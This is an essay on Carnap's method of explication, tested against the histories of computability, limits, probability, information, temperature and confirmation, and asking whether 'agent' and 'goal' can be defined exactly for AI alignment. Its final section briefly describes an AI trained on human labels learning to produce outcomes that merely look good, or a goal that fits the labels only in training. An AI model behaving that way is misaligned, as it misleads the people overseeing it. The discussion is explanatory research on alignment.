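# What made historical explications possible, and whether "agent" and "goal" meet the same conditions

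## Explication and the four conditions

Explication means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that can serve the same purpose in some inquiry. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) began to use the term in this sense in 1945, though scientists and mathematicians had been doing this for much longer. Almost everyone who works with limits, probability or computability (roughly, what a step-by-step procedure can work out) now uses an exact concept where earlier generations relied on an intuitive one.

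No exact versions of "agent" and "goal" have won that kind of agreement. Provisionally, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and a goal is whatever its actions aim at. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, want more exact definitions but disagree about whether to expect them. Some think agency will get an exact, widely accepted definition, as computability did. Others hold that people apply the word "agent" by making sense of behaviour as a whole, partly by their own standards, and that no definition could replace this judgement. There is also a case for settling for several partial definitions, each good for some purposes. Judging between these views requires some idea of why explication worked where it did, and Carnap's account is the natural place to start.

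### Carnap's method

Carnap gave his fullest description of the method in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the vague concept the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum, and he divided the work into two steps.

The first step in explicating a word is to say informally which use of it is meant, and to give some cases where it applies and some where it does not. Carnap, for example, wanted to explicate "true" as witnesses and scientists apply it to statements, not as in "a true friend". He thought philosophers often skipped this step, asking "What is life?" or "What is causality?" without checking that the word was clear enough to investigate. He found that the word "probability" was used for two different concepts: the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and an event's long-run frequency (De Benedetto 2023, *Carnap's Geometrical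 Methodology*).

In the second step one proposes an explicatum and states exact rules for its use, often in a definition. Carnap judged the proposal by four criteria:

- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one.
- Exactness: the rules of use are explicit and connect the new concept to a system of other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to state many general laws, or many theorems if it belongs to logic or mathematics.
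- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, as *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, points out. Simplicity only breaks ties. The ranking of the others is less clear, partly because Carnap wrote in 1963 that greater precision was the only essential requirement, yet his examples justify departures from ordinary usage by their fruitfulness. Many later commentators have put fruitfulness first.

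Fish are Carnap's best-known example. In an older everyday sense, a fish was an animal that lives in the water, so whales and seals counted. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap labelled "piscis" to keep the two apart: a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life. They could have drawn a boundary that included whales, but animals that merely share a habitat have few other properties in common. Zoologists can make many general statements that are true of every piscis, and this justified excluding whales. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, doubts one detail of this account, that a concept closer to the old one could have been just as exact, because many animals spend only part of their lives in the sea. An explicatum can also become an explicandum later. Österblom notes that Carnap's definition is now out of date,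 since biologists exclude whales mainly because of their ancestry.

Carnap's other main example involves three kinds of concept. "Warm" sorts things into classes, "warmer" compares them, and "temperature" assigns them numbers. Temperature is similar to the older concept because a thing that feels warmer than another usually has a higher temperature. It also appears in simple and important laws, such as the one that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. But the match is imperfect. A moderately heated room feels cool to someone coming from an overheated one and warm to the same person coming in from the snow, while the thermometer shows no change. People then say that the room only seemed warmer, not that the thermometer is wrong, so they trust the scientific concept over the one it replaced.

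Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that similarity is better understood as fitness for the same theoretical work than as overlap in extension. The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies, however one describes them: "the animal in this cage" and "the animal that ate my lunch" have the same extension if the caged animal ate the lunch. On the extensional reading, which the cases above suggest, a good explicatum keeps most of the old extension but may drop a few members, as piscis drops the whales. An example from mathematics supports Pinder's reading.

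In an ordered pair (x, y), it matters which item comes first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine required only that a definition of such pairs guarantee that if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. The mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition meets this requirement by identifying (x, y) with the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Thus (1, 2) becomes {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) becomes {{2}, {1, 2}}, and the one-member set shows which item comes first. Hardly anyone had thought of a pair as a set of sets before, and other constructions work equally well. They all play the same role, and no fact about what the term applied to before makes one of them the correct one. Carnap accepted that a concept can have several good replacements. He said that because the explicandum is inexact, we cannot decide exactly whether a replacement is right,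 only whether it is satisfactory for the purpose at hand.

### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson, who preferred to examine concepts as people ordinarily use them, objected in 1963 that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". For example, if the same object feels warm to one person and cold to another, someone might wonder whether it is really neither. Strawson thought a definition of temperature would not help them, because the puzzle is about warmth as people feel it.

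Pinder thinks that later writers have reduced Strawson's objection to a mere charge of irrelevance. On his reading, Strawson wanted two things from a solution to a philosophical puzzle: it should show which step in the reasoning is wrong (or why the odd conclusion is acceptable after all), and it should explain why things looked otherwise. A concept that scientists build for a narrower purpose may not give rise to the puzzle, and in that case it supplies neither. Strawson had a different objection to replacements that stay much closer to ordinary usage. He argued that to show such a replacement is worth having, one must relate it to the old concept, which already takes a good grasp of the old concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore asks why someone with an exact grasp of the explicandum would need the explicatum.

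Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting extremely thin slices, of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife. This comparison has a weakness, which the philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out and Österblom discusses. Strawson's philosopher has a question about ordinary concepts, but the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives.

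Carnap did better with Zeno's paradoxes, the ancient arguments that seem to show motion is impossible. To cross a room, a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on through infinitely many stretches, which seems an endless task. The puzzle is stated in ordinary language, but its solution uses the mathematics of infinite series. Infinitely many positive terms can have a finite sum, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. This arguably gives Strawson both things he asked for. It identifies the mistake, which was to assume that infinitely many stretches must add up to an infinite distance, and it explains why the assumption was tempting, since it is true of stretches of equal length.

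So whether an explication changes the subject seems to depend on the case. The explication of temperature does not solve the puzzle about felt warmth, while the exact treatment of infinite sums addresses the question people had been asking.

### What makes an explication possible

Carnap's criteria are useful for judging a candidate once someone has proposed it. They are much less useful for explaining why a good candidate appears at one time rather than another, or why some concepts resist explication for centuries. As Österblom observes, Carnap took his criteria from concepts that had already succeeded in science. A biologist in 1600 who knew all four criteria would still have had to discover which properties water animals share before piscis could seem like a good candidate.

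He did leave some hints. He insisted that the explicandum be clear in practice before anyone tries to replace it. He also noted that researchers in psychology had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoped to find laws connecting it with other quantities, found none and dropped the concept. So researchers can define a concept exactly too early, or define one that will never be useful enough to justify the effort.

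The four conditions are a proposed answer to the question Carnap left largely open. They are a hypothesis drawn from the history of successful explications, not an accepted theory.

The first condition is stable examples, meaning that the people who use the concept agree on many clear cases and many clear non-cases before anyone has defined it. One can test this by giving them a varied list, without a definition, and seeing whether they sort it the same way. Disagreement about borderline cases does no harm, since an explication can settle them either way, but disagreement about central cases is more serious because it leaves little for the new concept to be similar to.

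The second condition, closeness to mathematics, is that the concept already applies to mathematical or measurable objects, or obeys principles that people can state as axioms. A concept meets this condition if people can write down something exact about it before they can define it. "Warmer" meets it fairly easily. If one body is warmer than a second, and the second is warmer than a third, then the first is warmer than the third. "Warmer" therefore already puts bodies in order, and a numerical scale can follow that order.

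The third condition is an extensional target. A concept meets it if a definition succeeds by picking out the right things, even when it describes them in a new way. One test is whether users would accept a definition that sorts every case correctly but in unfamiliar terms. Someone who buys fish at a market may never think about gills, but that is no objection to a definition of "fish" that mentions them. "Fair verdict" seems not to meet this condition. If a formula matched every fair verdict by using the defendant's shoe size, people would say it had missed what made the verdicts fair. The condition should not be applied too strictly, though, because mathematicians accepted definitions of the ordered pair that were only stand-ins with the right relations to one another.

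The last condition is practical need. A community has a problem that it cannot solve without an exact concept, so it can tell whether a proposal works. The test is to name the problem and say who would notice if the definition failed. Astronomers had such a problem when they discovered Eris, a body more massive than Pluto, and had no agreed way to decide whether it was the tenth planet. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a widely accepted and largely unproblematic explication. But Österblom points to planetary scientists who oppose it, so a pressing need can evidently lead to a decision that not everyone accepts.

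The four conditions are drawn from successful explications, but failed ones may have met them too. The psychologists' abandoned quantities suggest that some did, since the researchers could measure what they had defined and still had no use for it. A concept also may not need to meet all four. The conditions are best treated as things to look for, and a concept may meet each one fully, partly or not at all.

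### A mouse in a maze

A mouse comes to a fork in a maze, where the left corridor leads to a piece of cheese and the right one to a dead end. Most people would say without hesitation that the mouse is an agent and that getting the cheese is its goal.

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. This maze has only one choice, so the mouse's policy might be "at the fork, go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1". A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to say how good it is for the agent. Let reaching the cheese count as 1 and the dead end as 0. The expected utility of the policy is the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

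0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

A mouse that always went left would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0.5. In a longer maze, one might instead use a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. For example, it could give a small penalty for every move so that shorter routes score higher. Formal work represents a goal by a function of one of these two kinds, so "the mouse is pursuing the cheese" becomes something like "the mouse's policy scores well on a function that ranks cheese above no cheese".

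Policies and utility functions are already exact concepts. But one can write down a policy for a wind-up toy that always veers left, and give it a score of 1 on the same utility function as the mouse, without supposing that the toy is trying to reach the cheese. An explication of "agent" would have to specify which systems count as agents, and why the mouse does if the toy does not. An explication of "goal" would have to specify what makes the cheese, rather than the left-hand corridor, the thing the mouse is pursuing.

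Alignment researchers want answers because a claim such as "this AI system has no goal that conflicts with its users' interests" can be tested or proved only as far as "goal" has a settled meaning. Strawson's objection has some force here. A definition of "goal" might be exact, simple and rich in theorems but leave out the systems whose behaviour made people worry, and a proof that used it would not address their concern.

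## What the successful cases had in common

Computability is the most useful case to start with. Within about ten years, logicians went from an informal concept to several exact ones, argued over them and reached agreement, and much of the argument survives in their papers and letters. This history fits the four conditions fairly well, though less neatly than short accounts suggest.

### Why logicians needed a definition

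In the 1930s logicians called a function on the whole numbers "effectively calculable" if a person could work out its value for any input by following fixed rules, without guesswork or insight. Addition, multiplication and the greatest common divisor of two numbers were obvious examples. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor is to divide the larger number by the smaller, then divide the smaller by the remainder, and continue in the same way until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 6, the last remainder before 0.

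Agreement on such examples was firm enough to rule out a definition. Many familiar functions arise by repeating simpler ones, as multiplication repeats addition and raising to a power repeats multiplication. Logicians had an exact definition of the functions built up in this way, which they now call primitive recursive. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that grows too fast to be primitive recursive, although a patient person could calculate any of its values by rule. This showed that primitive recursion did not cover everything calculable, and nobody concluded instead that Ackermann's function was not calculable.

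Clear non-cases were harder to find. In 1930 anyone could give examples of things that are not methods, such as guessing or checking infinitely many numbers one by one, but nobody could name a function and show that no method would calculate it. Logicians found the first such functions by using the new definitions, so they had started with stable examples of calculable functions but not of uncalculable ones.

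The agreement was also among specialists. "Effective" and "mechanical" are technical terms here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, argues that the raw idea of what "can be computed" leaves open whether the computing is done by people or machines, whether we mean them as they are or as they might be, and whether a calculation counts if nobody could finish it in practice. Logicians chose to ignore limits of time and paper but to insist that each step be simple enough for someone of fixed, limited ability. On Smith's account, they could have sharpened the idea in other ways. Only the sharpened concept, which was still informal, had an extension definite enough for an exact definition to match.

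Calculability was at least a concept about mathematical objects, because the inputs and outputs of a calculable function are numbers. Logicians could also state principles about calculability before they could define it. *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (Rescorla 2007) gives two. If two functions are calculable, then so is the function that applies one and then the other. And if a calculable function pairs inputs with outputs one to one, its inverse is also calculable, because we can try inputs in turn until the right output appears.

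The practical need came from the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), posed in 1928. It concerns first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Church-Turing Thesis*, David Hilbert and Ackermann, who posed the problem, wanted "a determinate, finite procedure" for deciding whether any given formula is universally valid, or true under every interpretation. Someone who found such a procedure would not have needed to define "procedure", because others could have read the instructions and checked that they worked. But a proof that no procedure exists has to cover all possible procedures, including those nobody has thought of.

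Number theory had similar problems. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, began with a class of them in which the task is to find a calculable function that equals 2 exactly when a certain proposition is true. One example is to find a calculable function f such that f(n) = 2 exactly when some positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Proving that no such function exists would again require a definition of "calculable".

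### Turing's human computer

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, approached the definition of computability by asking what a person does when calculating. In 1936, a "computer" was a person who calculated with pencil and paper, and Turing tried to reduce that person's work to its essentials.

Turing first supposed that the paper is divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Computation doesn't require a two-dimensional page, so he replaced the page with a tape one square wide. The computer can use only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. This limit has no important effect, since the computer can always write a string of existing symbols in place of a new one.

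The computer's next step depends on the symbols in view and on a "state of mind". Turing assumed that a person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to compare them digit by digit. He also assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the computer would confuse them.

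Turing then broke the work into steps too simple to divide further. In one step, the computer changes at most one symbol, on a square already in view, or shifts attention to squares within a fixed distance. Its state of mind may also change with either action. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next step.

A machine can copy all of this. It has an internal configuration for each state of mind. For each configuration and symbol, a table of instructions gives what to write, where to move and which configuration to enter next. One of Turing's first examples prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each. It uses four configurations. The first prints 0 and moves right, the second moves right, the third prints 1 and moves right, and the fourth moves right and returns to the first.

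"State of mind" is the vaguest part of Turing's analysis. Rescorla finds the phrase ill-defined and asks why only finitely many such states should be relevant. Turing offered a way to do without it. He imagined a human computer who stops after every step, leaves a note explaining how to continue, and then forgets everything. The note, which is only a string of symbols, can replace the state of mind.

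Turing did not claim to have proved that his machines can calculate everything a person can. He wrote that all arguments for this claim are bound to be "appeals to intuition" and so "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He gave three kinds: a direct analysis of how a person calculates, a proof that his definition was equivalent to one some readers might find more natural, and a list of large classes of numbers that his machines can compute. The list included π, e and all real algebraic numbers (the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients).

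This definition let Turing answer Hilbert and Ackermann. One can write each machine's table as a whole number and so list all the machines. Suppose some machine could determine whether each machine on the list prints digits for ever. One could then build another machine that prints the first digit of the first endless sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. When this machine reached its own place on the list, it would have to copy a digit it had not yet worked out, and it would get stuck. So no machine can make that test. From this Turing showed that no machine can determine whether a given machine will ever print a 0. He then wrote, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine does print a 0. A general method for recognising provable formulas would therefore also determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which no machine can do.

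### Why Gödel changed his mind

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, reached this result before Turing. He proposed a definition of effective calculability based on the λ-calculus, a notation for functions in which one calculates by repeated substitution. When he suggested it to Kurt Gödel around 1934, Gödel called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel thought it would be better to write down generally accepted properties of effective calculability as axioms and see what followed from them.

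That same year Gödel gave his own definition, of what are now called the general recursive functions. These are functions whose values one can derive from a set of equations by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. He did not yet claim that they included every calculable function. Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's, then proved that Church's definition and Gödel's pick out the same functions. Church counted this as evidence for both definitions, but Gödel remained unconvinced. *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church 1936) uses Church's definition to show that the decision problem for first-order logic has no solution.

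Turing outlined a proof in an appendix that his machines, too, compute the same functions. Such a proof translates each system into the other. One designs a machine that carries out the substitutions of the λ-calculus. For the other direction, one codes each stage of a machine's work as a number and shows that the step from one stage to the next is a λ-definable function. Gödel accepted Church's thesis, the claim that the calculable functions are exactly the recursive ones, only after seeing Turing's paper.

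By then Gödel had known for some time that two very different definitions agreed. Their agreement made it less likely that either was arbitrary, but both might still have left out the same calculable functions. Rescorla reports that Gödel later thought the earlier definitions covered the right functions but gave people little reason to believe they did. Turing supplied a reason by starting from the activity that the informal concept describes.

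The case therefore supports the idea of an extensional target. Logicians judged the definitions by which functions they covered, and nobody objected that people do not think of multiplication as marks on a tape. But Gödel, at least, also wanted an argument connecting the old concept to the new one. Such an argument matters most when examples cannot settle whether a definition is right. They could not settle it here, because nobody can check infinitely many functions one at a time, and there were no uncontroversial non-calculable functions to check against.

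### How many concepts of computability?

Wilfried Sieg and, separately, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich eventually took up Gödel's suggestion about axioms. De Benedetto argues in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure* (2021) that the two sets of axioms explicate different notions. Sieg's axioms concern what an idealised human calculator can do, which De Benedetto calls computorability and traces to Turing. Dershowitz and Gurevich's axioms concern what an algorithm can do, regardless of who or what carries it out. He calls this algorithmability and traces it to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov.

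Both notions move far from marks on a tape. Szabo explains in *Human and Machine Computation* that Turing's machines work on finite strings, whereas Sieg's axioms also allow any configuration that can be coded as a finite set built from other finite sets. A Turing machine can still compute everything that satisfies Sieg's axioms. Smith wants more freedom of this kind because people who calculate by hand add and discard sheets of paper, so their workspace does not keep the fixed shape of a tape.

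De Benedetto concludes that Carnap's two steps are too coarse to show the difference between the notions, so he adds a third. Clarifying the vague concept can yield more than one sharper but still informal concept, and each may then get its own exact version. Choosing between them does little harm here, because both lead to the same functions on numbers. A concept whose sharper versions had different extensions would be much harder to replace with a single exact concept.

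Rescorla accepts Church's thesis but denies that Turing analysed what it is to compute a function on numbers. A Turing machine works on symbols, such as rows of strokes, and computes a numerical function only once someone has said which number each row stands for. If the numbers are assigned oddly enough, almost any yes-or-no question about them becomes easy for a machine to answer.

Let X be a set of numbers for which no method can decide membership, such as the code numbers of the theorems of arithmetic. Call its members x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the remaining numbers y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on. Write x₀ as an empty row, y₀ as one stroke, x₁ as two strokes, y₁ as three, and so on. Every member of X then has an even number of strokes and every other number an odd one, so they can be sorted by a very simple machine that satisfies all of Turing's restrictions on symbols, states of mind and steps.

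One can object that this notation is illegitimate because nobody could work out which number a row of strokes stands for without already knowing what belongs to X. Rescorla agrees, and proposes that a notation must allow people to find the number for each symbol by a mechanical procedure. But this makes the analysis circular, because "mechanical procedure" is what it was supposed to explain. Choosing a single notation, such as a row of n strokes for the number n, would avoid the circularity, but the account would then leave out other ways of computing, such as the Babylonians' calculations in base 60.

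This is a serious objection to the claim that Turing captured the meaning of "computable", but a weaker one to an explication. Carnap did not require the new concept to have the same meaning as the old, and Rescorla allows that a mathematician defining a new term may simply pick a notation. Rescorla's argument does show how much the informal concept still contributes. People can dismiss the trick notation because they already agreed, before the definition, on which notations are usable.

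### Limits, probability, information and temperature

Four other concepts now have exact versions in general use. Any scores for them are judgements made in hindsight, but the low scores are still informative.

| Concept | Stable examples | Closeness to mathematics | Extensional target | Practical need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Partly: many calculable functions, no known non-calculable one | Fully | Fully | Fully: the Entscheidungsproblem |
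| Limit | Partly: some series in dispute | Fully | Fully | Partly: became pressing as the subject grew |
| Probability | Partly: firm for most games of chance | Fully | Partly: rules for combining values, few for assigning them | Fully: gambling, insurance, errors of measurement |
| Information | Barely | Partly: signals and their frequencies | Partly: the engineers' use only | Fully: the capacity of telephone and telegraph lines |
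| Temperature | Partly: hotter and colder, but no agreed fixed points | Partly: an order, but no scale | Mostly | Fully: comparing readings between places |

Mathematicians used limits for more than a century before they defined them exactly. To find the slope of the curve y = x², they took a small step h, calculated ((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h, and then dropped the h. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that they could not treat h as nonzero when they divided by it and then as zero when they dropped it. The modern definition of a limit avoids this problem. A sequence has the limit L if, for every positive number ε, all its terms from some point on lie within ε of L.

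The examples were not fully settled. Leibniz and Euler both gave the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … the sum 1/2, but on the modern definition it has no sum, because its running totals alternate between 1 and 0. The need for exact definitions also came partly from mathematical work. Mathematicians kept using the calculus despite Berkeley's complaint, since it gave correct answers. But in 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions (roughly, functions whose graphs have no jumps) is continuous, and five years later Niels Henrik Abel found an exception. To see what had gone wrong, mathematicians had to distinguish two kinds of convergence, which is almost impossible without exact definitions.

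Probability began with games of chance, where most answers were uncontroversial. Even there, the mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued in 1754 that the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses is 2/3. He reasoned that the game stops if the first toss is heads, which leaves three possible outcomes. Nearly everyone else said 3/4, because the three outcomes are not equally likely. In 1933 Kolmogorov gave the axioms that mathematicians now use: probabilities are never negative, the probability of all the possibilities together is 1, and the probability that one of several incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

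These axioms leave open what probability is. Long-run frequencies can satisfy them, and so can a careful person's degrees of belief, or even the shares of a country's land in each of its provinces, which have nothing to do with chance. People who disagree about what "the probability of rain is 0.3" means can still do the same calculations, and the disagreement continues ninety years after the axioms were published.

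Information fits the pattern least well. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Laboratories, defined the average information from a source as −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of its possible messages. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 because its results are less surprising. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so by his definition a page of random letters carries more information than a page of an encyclopedia, and the definition would fail badly as an account of the everyday word.

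Shannon's measure of information succeeded because engineers had a problem it could solve. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, defined using this measure, and that suitable codes can send messages at any rate below that capacity with as few errors as one likes, but not at any rate above it. He also showed that a few plausible axioms lead to his formula, but said the real justification for his definitions lay in their consequences. Other exact concepts of information suit other purposes.

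People could rank things by warmth before they could measure temperature. To put numbers on a thermometer, they needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included melting butter, the heat of the human body and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Even boiling water was unreliable, because its temperature varies with the air pressure and somewhat with the vessel. Mercury and alcohol thermometers marked to agree at freezing and boiling also differ by several degrees in between, and people could not find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature without already having a trustworthy thermometer.

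Scientists improved temperature measurement gradually. They used rough thermometers to find steadier fixed points, then used those points to make better thermometers. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared instruments of the same type with one another and rejected types whose members disagreed. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale based on the theory of heat engines rather than the behaviour of any one substance. Anyone who had judged the concept of temperature in 1700 by whether it had stable examples would have rated it poorly. The agreed cases that a numerical scale needed came largely from the research itself.

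### Carnap's degree of confirmation

Carnap's own work includes a failed explication that we can use to test the conditions. Most of *Logical Foundations of Probability* is an attempt to explicate one of his two concepts of probability, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Scientists constantly weigh evidence, so they had a use for the concept, and it already had close ties to mathematics.

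Carnap's method works by giving a weight to every possible state of a simple world. Imagine a box of three balls, each either green or blue. Carnap first divided the weight equally among the possible totals: three green balls, two, one or none. Each gets 1/4. He then divided each share equally among the arrangements that produce that total. "Green, green, green" is the only arrangement with three green balls, so it keeps the whole 1/4. "Green, green, blue" is one of three arrangements with two green balls, so it gets 1/12. If the first two balls turn out to be green, the degree of confirmation that the third is green is

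(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

Before any draws the figure was 1/2, so two green balls have made a third more likely, as most people would expect.

In the 1940s and 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the results of Carnap's method depend on which words one starts with. He invented the word "grue". For this box, we can define a ball as grue if it is one of the first two and green, or if it is the third and blue. Likewise, a ball is "bleen" if it is one of the first two and blue, or if it is the third and green. The first two balls were green, so they were also grue. If we repeat Carnap's calculation with "grue" and "bleen" in place of "green" and "blue", the arithmetic is identical, and the degree of confirmation that the third ball is grue is 3/4. But if the third ball is grue, it is blue. The same evidence and method therefore make it 3/4 likely that the ball is green and 3/4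 likely that it is blue.

Carnap answered that his method should use only purely qualitative predicates, and that "grue" is not one because its definition mentions a position in the sequence. Goodman replied that this depends on which predicates a speaker starts with. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if among the first two, and bleen if the third", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions position. Most people are sure that "green" is the right predicate to use, but it is hard to say why in a way that the formal method can apply.

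Even without strange words, a second choice remained open. If all eight arrangements of the three balls get equal weight, the chance that the third is green stays at 1/2 whatever the first two were. Carnap rejected this weighting because nobody could then learn from experience. But by 1952 he had described a continuous range of methods that do allow learning, some faster than others, and logic alone could not determine which to use. Many statisticians now accept that some such choice is unavoidable and calculate how far evidence should change a starting opinion. That is a real achievement, but not the single logical measure Carnap had hoped for.

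Goodman's "grue" and Rescorla's trick notation both redescribe the same objects in a perverse way, so that a formal method gives an unacceptable result. For computability, people can exclude the bad notations because they share a fairly definite sense of what one can work out by rule, and the remaining notations all give the same set of computable functions. But for confirmation, they have strong opinions about only a few predicates and no agreed rule for the rest, and even reasonable choices of method lead to different numbers.

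### Which conditions seem necessary

Closeness to mathematics or measurement is the condition most likely to be necessary, at least for concepts meant to support theorems or numerical laws. All five successful cases had some of it from the start, though temperature had little more than an ordering from colder to hotter. It is clearly not sufficient, because confirmation had plenty of it and still was not successfully explicated.

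Practical need also appears in every case, including the failure. Success seems to have depended less on how much people wanted a concept than on whether they would notice if a proposed version of it were wrong. Shannon's engineers could build codes and count the errors. Hilbert's problem was equally demanding, because a definition had to be exact enough to support a proof about all methods and broad enough that nobody could produce a method it missed. Scientists wanted a measure of evidence, but if Carnap's method gave 3/4 and a rival gave 2/3, they had no independent way to find out which was right.

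Explication probably also requires some stable examples, though fewer than one might suppose. The successful explications began with a core of cases that people agreed on, sometimes only specialists, and the work of explication added others, such as non-calculable functions, reliable fixed points, and the difference between two kinds of convergence. For information, even the core came from engineering rather than ordinary usage. An extensional target, meaning a settled set of cases for the definition to match, looks helpful but not necessary. It made the explication of computability unusually tidy, but people use the probability calculus every day without a settled account of which values are correct.

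These conclusions rest on six cases, too few to cover the sixteen ways a concept can meet or miss four conditions. Successes are also overrepresented, because they become famous and most abandoned explications go unrecorded. Tennant, a philosopher who thinks Turing's explication stands out for its economy, discusses it alongside a failure that was recorded, the long search for a criterion of cognitive significance. Such a criterion would separate statements that say something about the world from those that only seem to. The philosopher A. J. Ayer published a revised criterion in 1946, and three years later Church showed that it would admit almost any statement. Philosophers could detect errors in a proposed criterion, but no replacement won general acceptance. They had never agreed on whether central examples, such as the claims of ethics, counted as cognitively significant.

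Neither a low nor a high score today would settle whether "agent" and "goal" can be made exact. A biologist or physicist might have given low scores to concepts that later became exact. Goodman's example suggests also testing whether a proposed definition gives the same answer when someone describes the same system in different but equally accurate terms.

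## The case that agency can be defined as computability was

Some researchers think that agency is now roughly where computability was in the early 1930s, in that people know a great deal about it informally but lack the right mathematics. These researchers work in agent foundations, a small field that looks for mathematical accounts of agents, goals and related ideas, mainly in the hope of making powerful AI systems safe. Among them, Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that researchers are in a position to find an exact concept of agency, and Wentworth (2022) argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that they need one.

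### Enough experience, not enough mathematics

Altair starts from the claim that agency is "substrate-independent", meaning that it does not depend on what a system is made of. A clerk with a pencil can carry out the same calculation as a silicon chip, and a theory of calculation can ignore the difference between them. If agency is similar, a mouse and a computer program could both be agents for the same reason, and researchers could study that reason without studying neurons or chips. Altair admits that he and his colleagues are not sure which substrate-independent thing agency is, so they are still looking for the right mathematical objects.

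He next claims that researchers have already seen enough agents. He contrasts agency with chemistry, where everyday observations fit far too many theories of matter for anyone to find the true one by thinking. With agents, he says, "we're lacking understanding of the information we already have". He thinks that whether thought alone is enough depends on the era. In his view, Archimedes could not have discovered computability theory, even though he knew people who could calculate, because nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. But people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have discovered it without knowing about transistors.

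Altair is fairly sure that exact concepts exist for several kinds of system, including corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. He sees his job as learning or inventing enough mathematics to state these concepts, and then proving theorems about them. Experiments play almost no part in this. When commenters objected, he replied that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, he did not yet have a theory to test.

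This argument relies on two of the four conditions, stable examples and closeness to mathematics, and it only partly supports either. People can have long experience of something without being able to sort cases of it consistently. In 1700 everyone had felt heat and cold, but nobody had reliable fixed points for a thermometer. One of Altair's critics in the comments makes a similar point about agents, that humans seem to fit the usual models of an agent in some respects but not others, and that finding out which seems to require data.

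Substrate independence is also weaker support than it appears. A joke is the same whether printed or told aloud, and most adults have heard thousands of jokes, but few people expect a theorem about what makes something funny. A purely mathematical theory of agency would be hopeless if agency depended on a system's material. Substrate independence removes that obstacle but doesn't show that such a theory exists.

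### Goodhart's law and True Names

Wentworth begins with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for total weight, it made a few heavy lumps of steel. Wentworth uses the story to illustrate a version of Goodhart's law in which a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once people or machines optimize for it.

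He applies the law to a deliberately simple plan for AI, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and train a system to bring about the good ones. People sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so a powerful system would learn to produce outcomes that look good to them. Even if every label were right, the system might learn a goal that matched the labels only during training. Wentworth compares this with human evolution, which selected people for having offspring but produced people who use contraception. In both cases the results look fine at first and go wrong when the system optimizes harder or meets new conditions.

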